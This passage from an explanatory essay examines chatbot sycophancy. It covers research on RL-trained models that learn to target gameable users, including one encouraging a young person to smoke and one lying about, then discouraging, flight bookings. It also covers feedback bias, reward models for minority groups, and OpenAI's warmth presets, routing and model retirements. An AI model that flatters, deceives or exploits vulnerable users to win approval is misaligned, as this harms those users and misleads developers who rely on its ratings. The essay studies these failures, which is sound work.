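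When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the clues that set off the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on statistics for the whole population, and recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data.

Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in a flight-booking task it led to a subtler form of deception. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had after the original training, the model learned to talk people out of booking.

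Paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. With real users, it may have the whole conversation and memories of earlier ones.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights in three adapted versions of these settings, and made half of the simulated users gameable. They measured the difference in how harmfully each model treated the two groups, which an overall average would have hidden. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replied, "Go for it!" When a cautious new parent asked about smoking to relieve stress, the chatbot suggested healthier options.

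Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the general advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). Further experiments found that larger models responded better to an explicit role as a therapist but also picked up more easily on a writing style that sought validation, and these two effects explained the difference. The therapy result also depended on safety training, since two medium-sized models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models.

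Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted this in the general advice setting, but not reliably in the other two settings.

Both studies show that this kind of targeting can happen, but not how often it does in products. Neither used feedback from real people, and all the models were probably far smaller than GPT-4o. Eshuijs and colleagues also found low agreement between the model that simulated users' ratings and a second model. Because half of their users were gameable, their study doesn't test whether newer training methods would single out a group as small as 2 per cent.

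### Who is missing from the feedback

Ratings from real users have a different weakness because most people never give any. Suppose 1,000 people receive a reply and 800 are satisfied. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the developer receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. That is an approval rate of 29 per cent, although 80 per cent of users were satisfied.

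The developer can't tell from the ratings alone what share of users are satisfied. It would get the same 28 ratings if only half of the users were satisfied and 1.6 per cent of them responded, along with 4 per cent of the others.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply. They hid most of the scores, leaving bad replies up to 30 times as likely as good ones to keep theirs. The average of the remaining scores was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction, which grouped conversations by topic and used rough outside knowledge of how often people press each feedback button, reduced the error to 4–13 points. Without that knowledge, similar methods were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

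They also cite a real product whose ratings suggested that 34 per cent of its replies were good when the true figure was 83 per cent. This example comes from their own earlier filing, so it is weaker evidence than the simulation. Their method also assumes that most people who leave no rating are satisfied. With a flattering chatbot, the bias could easily go the other way if delighted users press thumbs-up while those who find the flattery slightly embarrassing leave no rating.

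Instead of ratings, developers can use behaviour, such as whether someone copies a reply, to infer what users like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they like it. If GPT-4o comforted a user, the time they spent talking to it may be the only sign in their behaviour that they valued the conversation.

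People who leave are also easy to miss. *CharacterFlywheel* measures engagement over one week in two ways. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which people use the chatbot, and "depth" is the average amount of use among people who use it. Suppose 100 users each spend 30 minutes over three days with the old version. With the new one, 20 quit and the other 80 each spend 40 minutes over four days. Breadth rises by 7 per cent and depth by 33 per cent, although a fifth of the users have gone. A week is also too short to detect most of the harm a chatbot can do by agreeing with users.

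Adding public protests to thumbs data would not produce a representative sample either, because both come from people with unusually strong reactions.

### Looking for groups and rare harm

The most direct remedy is to report results separately for different groups of users. This would reveal the two tastes in the first example and can make rare harm easier to see. In the A/B test with false alarms, looking only at the 500 vulnerable people in each arm would raise the z-score from 0.7 to about 1.8, because almost all the false alarms come from other users.

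However, to estimate an effect among 5 per cent of users as precisely as among all users, a developer needs about 20 times as many people, unless it can recruit that group directly. Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. If nothing has changed in 20 separate groups, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. The developer can guard against this by requiring a z-score of about 3 instead of 1.96, but detecting the doubling of harm would then take about 450,000 users on each model instead of 235,000.

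Sensitive information is a harder problem because a developer can't report results for people with bipolar disorder unless it knows, or guesses, who has it. Guessing from conversations amounts to an unrequested diagnosis. As with OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania, many of the people the software picked out would be healthy, so the group's average would again understate any harm to the vulnerable ones.

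The same information could help a model exploit people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours training on individual preferences, but acknowledges that a model that knows someone's emotional vulnerabilities could use them to persuade that person. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, descriptions of users' characters allowed the model to target them.

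Common user categories miss some groups. Breaking down results by age, country and subscription would not have separated the woman with the controlling partner from the man who fears his neighbours. Combining characteristics soon leaves too few people in each group to study. Ten yes-or-no questions define 1,024 groups, which would average about 98 people each in a test with 100,000 users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* investigates whether one method can protect many overlapping groups while needing only modestly more data as their number grows, but somebody has to specify the groups beforehand.

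A developer can avoid naming groups by looking at quantiles. The 5th percentile, for example, is the well-being of the person who is worse off than 95 per cent of users. If a new model makes most people slightly happier and a tenth of them much less happy, the average may rise while the 5th percentile falls. Low percentiles need more data than the average. If well-being follows a bell curve, measuring the 5th percentile as precisely as the average takes about 4.5 times as many people, and the 1st percentile about 14 times as many. Harm to 0.5 per cent of users would hardly move the 5th percentile.

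Quantiles also don't track individuals. If one user's well-being rises from 20 to 40 while another's falls from 40 to 20, every quantile stays the same, though the second user is much worse off. To detect this, researchers must follow the same people over time. Kirk and colleagues did this and found users who liked a chatbot less but were sadder to leave it. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people's lives change for other reasons.

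It is probably better to count the gravest outcomes, such as suicide attempts, directly, because a rise in average satisfaction should not cancel out a rise in those. This requires very large numbers of users and long follow-up, and the developer has to decide in advance what to count. It could combine several tests or keep counting after release, but by then the people it counts have already been harmed.

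### Training for more than one group

Developers can also use the distributional reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. If raters disagree about a reply, the range should be wide. Suppose a flattering reply has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, while a candid one has an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary reward model would score the flattering reply higher. A cautious developer could compare the 1st percentiles, which are about −1.3 and 0.3, and choose the candid one.

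The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction a rater had followed. They then tested it on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 per cent of pairs. For the better of two distributional versions, the figure was 32 per cent when replies were compared by their average scores, but 13 per cent when they were compared by the 1st percentile of their scores. With the 1st percentile, that version was still about as accurate as the ordinary model at identifying helpful replies to harmless requests, at 66 per cent against 68.

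A developer can also use the range to detect that something is missing. From the replies alone, the reward model could explain 53 or 63 per cent of the variation when all raters had followed the same instruction, depending on which one, and 41 per cent when the data mixed the two. But the range doesn't show who disagrees or why. A developer that avoids every divisive reply may end up with a bland chatbot that pleases neither users who want warmth nor those who want brevity. And if vulnerable users like flattery as much as everyone else does, there is no disagreement to detect.

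Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues go further in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) and train a separate reward model for each of a fixed number of groups. They assign every user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's choices, retrain each model on its group's members, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. Then they train a single chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. In the example with three replies, this approach would choose the middling reply, because the warm and plain replies are each some group's last choice.

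Their experiments show that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices with 67 per cent accuracy and the other's with 70 per cent. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

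Because Chakraborty and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, overall accuracy fell from 69 to 57 per cent. If they had weighted the groups by size, as an ordinary test would, it would have stayed at about 69 per cent and hidden the minority's loss.

The MaxMin chatbot did better for the smaller group than a chatbot trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data. GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the MaxMin chatbot to the original chatbot in 60 per cent of comparisons for the smaller group and 57.5 per cent for the larger. For the single-reward chatbot, the figures were 45 and 55 per cent. Protecting the minority did not worsen the majority's results in this test, but each group contained only a few dozen simulated users, and the evaluation used just 50 prompts.

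The method has drawbacks that such a small test doesn't reveal. Someone must choose the number of groups, and each user has to rate several replies before the software can place them. Putting the worst-off group first can also leave most users much worse off. If one manner scores 10 points with 98 per cent of users and 4 with the rest, while another scores 5 with everyone, MaxMin chooses the second, although the average falls from 9.9 to 5. It also isn't clear which group is worst off, because users' comparisons show only how much better one reply is than another. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would leave its choices unchanged but could make another group the worst off.

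MaxMin also groups people by the replies they like, so it can put people in the same group even if those replies affect them differently. If people seeking validation did form their own group and had the lowest scores, the method would train the chatbot to please them. This could give the 23-year-old who asked about smoking more encouragement to start.

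## Personality settings, routing and access to old models

Researchers have mostly used simulated users to test training methods that serve several groups at once. OpenAI has used simpler measures in ChatGPT, such as changing the default model's manner, adding settings to adjust it, sending some conversations to a different model, and keeping GPT-4o available for a while. None of these suits everyone who complained in 2025, partly because people wanted different things and what some of them wanted may have been bad for them.

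### A warmer default

In mid-August 2025, about a week after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In the post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

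The post contained no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The two can differ. If a chatbot says "Good question" only about the one question in ten that is good, the praise is accurate. If it opens every reply that way, most of the praise is unearned, though this is a much smaller fault than encouraging someone to follow a bad plan. A sycophancy test that looks for false claims and bad plans might not count unearned praise, so OpenAI's claim could be true without addressing what annoyed people.

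A new default reaches everyone, including people who never open a settings menu and people on the free plan, who could not go back to GPT-4o. But it also reaches people who were happy with the old manner. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was now "leaking into responses" and hoped the change applied only to the ChatGPT app.

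OpenAI went further in November, three months after the main complaint had been that GPT-5 was cold. *GPT-5.1*, OpenAI's announcement of the next version, described the fast model as "warmer by default and more conversational". Some users soon complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

Frequent changes to the default are hard on people who get used to a particular manner, though one can defend them as ordinary tuning meant to bother as few people as possible. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed the default manner four times in just over four months, across three models. It made the default more conversational on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. It cut down on teasing phrases at the ends of replies on 16 March and made everyday conversation more natural on 28 May.

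In the latest change, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for users on the free and low-cost Go plans, to give shorter, less flattering replies. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, subscribers to the more expensive plans kept a chattier main model. ChatGPT's manner therefore depended on what users paid, which has little to do with what they like or what is good for them.

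Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version also made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model ChatGPT used in August. ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. This drop is probably real, because it is about 2.2 times what chance would typically produce if the old version's standard error was similar to the new version's, which is about 0.97.

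The experiments in which warmer models made more mistakes might lead one to expect the opposite. The replies were also 12 per cent shorter, and OpenAI may have changed other things, so the errors need not come from the reduced flattery. But the update shows that a developer can't assume a less flattering model will be more accurate. Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, adds that OpenAI's note gave no comparative results on whether the flattery had fallen.

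### Presets and controls

When GPT-5.1 came out, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said of ChatGPT's manner that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*. OpenAI responded by expanding the presets, ready-made personalities that users can choose from a menu.

ChatGPT had four preset personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, before OpenAI expanded the range. OpenAI renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) connects the expansion to users' attachment to ChatGPT's personality and their open rebellion when it changes. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes the separate controls OpenAI introduced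 on 19 December 2025 for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and the use of headings and lists, each of which users can set to more, less or default.

The settings have an immediate effect. After a weekend of testing them, the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* could make ChatGPT sound like someone from human resources or an overly dramatic friend. By June 2026 the menu offered seven presets: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical.

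OpenAI intends the presets to change style, not substance. It writes in a help page, *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, that a preset does not alter what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. The page shows how each preset might answer someone who asks whether they are overthinking an hour without a reply to a message. The Efficient reply is, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply is that they probably are overthinking it, "but that's not a moral failing". The two replies give much the same verdict, so they fairly illustrate warmth without sycophancy. However, OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and few users would press hard for a different answer to this question.

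OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the warmth control with two answers to a request for job interview tips. The warmer one starts with "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The less warm one also tells the user to research the company and confirm the arrangements in advance. A user who chose the warmer style would therefore have received slightly less advice, though one pair of examples proves little. OpenAI says that turning warmth down keeps answers the same length and equally complete, but it doesn't say this about turning warmth up.

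Settings let someone who finds sympathy tiresome turn it down without taking it away from anyone else. They work less well for people whose tastes depend on the task. A preset applies to all of a user's chats, so someone who wants brisk answers at work and warmer ones at night has to switch it or ask for a different tone in the conversation. OpenAI takes a more flexible approach in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. According to Tom's Guide, the company dropped most of the detailed style instructions and now asks the model to adapt its tone to each person.

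### Who chooses the warmest setting

Letting people choose a chatbot's personality could put the most vulnerable users on the riskiest setting. A lonely person has more reason than most to choose a warm chatbot, and someone with a delusion may prefer a chatbot that is less likely to question it.

There is little direct evidence about who uses the settings. In its post about goblins, OpenAI reported that the preset by then called Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses. A few very active users could account for much of that share, so it does not show how many people use the preset. Still, it suggests that a preset can exist for months and shape only a small part of what ChatGPT writes. The post has no figures for Friendly or the warmth control.

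The trial results are mixed and only suggestive. A little over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot, but that choice was about agreement, not tone. In the MIT Media Lab trial, an expressive voice left already dependent users less dependent than text did. These results don't show that vulnerable people avoid warm settings, but it would also be wrong to assume that they all choose them or that the choice always harms them.

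Even if the objection is right, personality settings may do less harm than a warm default. Suppose a service has a million users, 5,000 of them vulnerable, and a very warm manner raises a vulnerable user's risk of serious harm from 1 to 2 per cent.

| Who gets the very warm manner | Vulnerable users affected | Extra cases of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of all users, vulnerable or not | 500 | 5 |
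| 10% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones | 1,500 | 15 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 50 |

If vulnerable people are three times as likely as others to choose the warm setting, it does three times as much harm as it would if everyone were equally likely to choose it, but still less than a third of the harm of making everyone's chatbot that warm. These numbers are invented, and the result would be different if the alternative were a neutral manner for everybody. A defender of settings could reply that this alternative isn't realistic, because people who want warmth can write their own instructions or move to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

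In the third row, vulnerable people make up about 1.5 per cent of those on the warm setting, compared with 0.5 per cent of all users. A developer should therefore test each setting separately. Ibrahim and colleagues found that even a plain instruction to be warm can make a model less accurate. A model that passes a sycophancy test on its default setting might fail it on a warmer one.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a Model Spec section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if someone sees the assistant as a companion. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so users can't override this limit on warmth, though the models may not always follow it.

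### When a setting spreads or disappears

A preset may also affect people who don't choose it. After GPT-5.1's launch, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI eventually traced this to the Nerdy preset, which had its own written instructions and its own reward signal in training. That signal tended to score replies higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of all mentions of the word, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

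The other third appeared in responses to people who had not chosen the preset. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instructions were present. OpenAI thinks the behavior spread to other conversations, and that reusing the model's replies as training examples then reinforced it.

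The goblin references were harmless, but the same thing could happen with warmth. If OpenAI rewarded validating language in training for the Friendly preset, people on Default or Efficient might receive more of it too. There is no evidence that this has happened. It would be harder to notice, because investigators can count goblins with a word search but would have to judge each reply to find unwarranted agreement.

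OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, a few months after giving it that name, so people who liked it lost it. Changes elsewhere in the product can affect any kind of personality setting. In late 2026 OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's conversational mode with its Work mode, which is for completing tasks. TechRadar quoted one early user's complaint that "every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone" in a report with that title. Users in the trial could restore something like the old manner by selecting a model called "Latest", but it was unclear whether that option would last.

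### Routing sensitive conversations

Settings let users decide for themselves, but since September 2025 OpenAI has also used routing to make some decisions for them. On 2 September it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", as Wu records. OpenAI expected these slower models to handle such conversations more safely.

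On 27 September, after users began protesting the switching, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might change models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had disclosed the practice before most of the complaints, but a person who had selected GPT-4o and missed the announcement could easily have been unaware of it. According to OpenAI's release notes of 3 October, ChatGPT identified the active model only when a user asked.

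According to the same notes, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, to recognise distress, and reported that it now handled such questions as well as the reasoning model. ChatGPT then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, which gave people quicker answers. OpenAI said the updated model would use supportive language to calm conversations down and, where appropriate, refer people to crisis services.

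Users called this paternalistic because they had paid for GPT-4o and picked it from a menu, yet the service replaced it when they most wanted it. The wide range of subjects that could trigger the switch made this worse. In its notes, OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example, but Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include an adult calmly discussing a parent's death.

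Many of the complaints were also about quality. In Wu's sample, 5,746 posts, or 21 per cent of those that made a demand, asked OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved, including routing, hidden instructions and safety filters. Of these, 39 per cent argued that there was no equivalent alternative, 30 per cent mentioned interaction style or response quality, and only 15 per cent cited users' rights. Most of these people might have minded the switching less if they had liked the model they were switched to.

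The safety case for routing is fairly strong. OpenAI's clinicians and Kirgis and colleagues both judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. Kirgis and colleagues also found that, in ChatGPT, the two models referred people to outside help about equally often. They differed mainly in how much they flattered users, raised the emotional stakes and went along with delusions, and adding a helpline number to GPT-4o's replies would not have fixed those problems.

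Routing also has an advantage over removing a model or changing the default, since it can leave most conversations unaffected. How many depends on how accurately the software detects distress. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves acute distress, and the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would switch models in 90 that involved acute distress and 999 that did not.

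Switching is easy to justify if being switched wrongly is only a small annoyance. The benefit to each person in distress has to be only about 11 times as large as the harm to each of the others, and the benefit of a safer reply to someone who is planning suicide is far larger than that. But a person who has just confided something painful may feel rejected when the tone changes, and may learn to avoid mentioning sadness in order to keep the model they like. The software would then fail to switch some people who need it. This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly users' complaints.

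OpenAI could make routing less paternalistic and still protect users by telling them whenever it switches models and why. It could also let them switch back after an ordinary emotional conversation, but not after signs of mania or suicidal planning. A notice might upset some people, but users who discovered the switch themselves were also upset, and became suspicious of every reply.

### Old models and their weights

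Keeping an old model available is the only one of these measures that gives attached users what they asked for. A friendlier GPT-5 or a warmth control doesn't bring back the particular model they miss. Legacy access also helps people whose work depends on how a particular model behaves.

A company that keeps an old model available also keeps its faults. It can add filters and instructions in the app, but access through the API may lack these protections. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API. People who wanted the ChatGPT version also could never rely on the API to provide it permanently. Wu notes that in March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, meaning one it would not keep changing. OpenAI had not done so by August 2026.

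Giving users longer notice costs less than keeping an old model available. It gives them time to save conversations, adapt their instructions, try other models and, in some cases, say goodbye. Wu found that 3,203 posts, 12 per cent of those that made a demand, asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or an adequate replacement. Nearly half of these posts also complained that no equivalent existed, and for the people who wrote them, longer notice would only have delayed the loss.

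In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and users complained again. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. One user quoted by TechRadar asked OpenAI not to retire GPT-5.6 "before there's a decent replacement". Another argued that people who use ChatGPT for conversation want someone to talk to about life, philosophy and relationships, not a more efficient worker. These protests appear to be much smaller than the campaign for GPT-4o, but they suggest that people can become fond of a model that isn't unusually flattering.

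Releasing GPT-4o's weights would give users the most secure access, since no company could withdraw the model. It would also remove every protection that depends on OpenAI's servers, including routing, age checks and later corrections. Only 976 posts in Wu's sample, or 3.5 per cent of those that made a demand, asked for long-term preservation or independent use of any kind. A release would probably first serve a small group of users with the skills to run the model, along with companies that might offer it to everyone else on their own terms.

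Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a more limited promise. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. One of its reasons was that retiring a model is a loss for users who value it.

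Anthropic said it was exploring ways to keep some of its retired models available, but it did not promise continued access. Storing a model doesn't immediately help users who miss it, but it lets the company decide later what to do with the model, and it costs little compared with running the model for the public. The opensource4o coalition's smallest request is similar. It asks OpenAI not to delete GPT-4o's weights while it decides what to do with them, which OpenAI could agree to without exposing anyone to further risk from the model.

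### Choice and protection

None of these measures settles whether a company should supply the warmth that people ask for. Altman has defended both sides. His August 2025 post expressed worry about users' long-term well-being but also spoke of treating "adult users like adults", as Windows Central reported. OpenAI repeated that principle in its January 2026 announcement of GPT-4o's retirement.

The argument for choice rests on adults' freedom to decide how they spend their evenings and whom they confide in. Adults may drink, gamble, stay in bad relationships and read horoscopes, and a warm chatbot is milder than most of these. Many users report that warm chatbots help them, and someone with no one else to talk to may lose more from a colder chatbot than a person with a large family would gain. This freedom does not extend to children, and OpenAI has introduced software that estimates whether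 a user is under 18. If a company removes something from all adults because it harms a few, the majority lose it because of a problem they don't have.

Critics answer that people wanting something is weak evidence that it is good for them if the product shaped that want. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder to leave a chatbot they had come to like less. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often took sycophantic chatbots to be objective, which suggests that they did not know what they were choosing. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the question, since it earns money from returning users. Arizona's attorney general sued the company in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT excessively flattering in order to keep people, including minors, on it for as long as possible. A court has yet to rule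 on the allegation.

Without evidence of harm, this argument would also discount preferences shaped by books, teachers and friends, yet nobody thinks a love of music is worthless because a teacher encouraged it. The average harms in the trials are small, and some people disliked the friendliest chatbot, so trying a warm chatbot doesn't make everyone want one. If users don't know that a chatbot is sycophantic, the obvious remedy is to tell them. An adult who reads a clear warning and still prefers GPT-4o has a much better claim to keep using it than one who believes it is impartial.

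However, a warning works only for people who can recognise that it applies to them. A man who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him does not think he is deluded, and a person in a manic episode may feel better than ever. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it admitted that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. People in those states are poorly placed to judge whether the encouragement is good for them. Their misjudgement can also hurt other people, such as a partner who never gets an apology.

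Supporters of choice can accept all of this and still object to removing a model. If only certain conversations are dangerous, OpenAI can route those to another model and leave the rest alone. Removal may also cause harm. Windows Central quotes a Reddit user who reported becoming more depressed and relapsing into an eating disorder as OpenAI changed and then withdrew the models they had grown used to. This is a single unverified account, but many of the reports of harm from GPT-4o are also unverified.

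The counterargument is that routing works only when the software recognises a problem. A delusion can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless, and in the Wan case the alleged harm came from what might have looked like practical advice on medication. If a company knows that one model behaves worse than another in such conversations, keeping it available means relying on imperfect detection to protect people who do not know they are at risk. A person's dependence on a model may be a reason to withdraw it gradually and offer support, but it is not much of a reason to keep it forever.

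Roon, an OpenAI employee, put this view most bluntly in November 2025, when he called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model." On this view, a model with a serious safety flaw is a bad model even if its users love it and most of them are never harmed. Wu confirms from a list of signatories with verified employment that Roon was on OpenAI's technical staff in July 2026.

The campaign has answered this view less directly. In many posts, supporters object to treating attachment as a sickness. Of the posts that Wu counted as opposing stigma, 38 per cent also included trust or a continuing relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and 32 per cent included an appeal to wider social values. The campaign's most frequent demand, for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, may be its best answer. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o for three months after roon's post, and when it retired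 the model it cited low use and better alternatives. If OpenAI considered GPT-4o too badly aligned to keep, it should have told its customers so while they were still using it.
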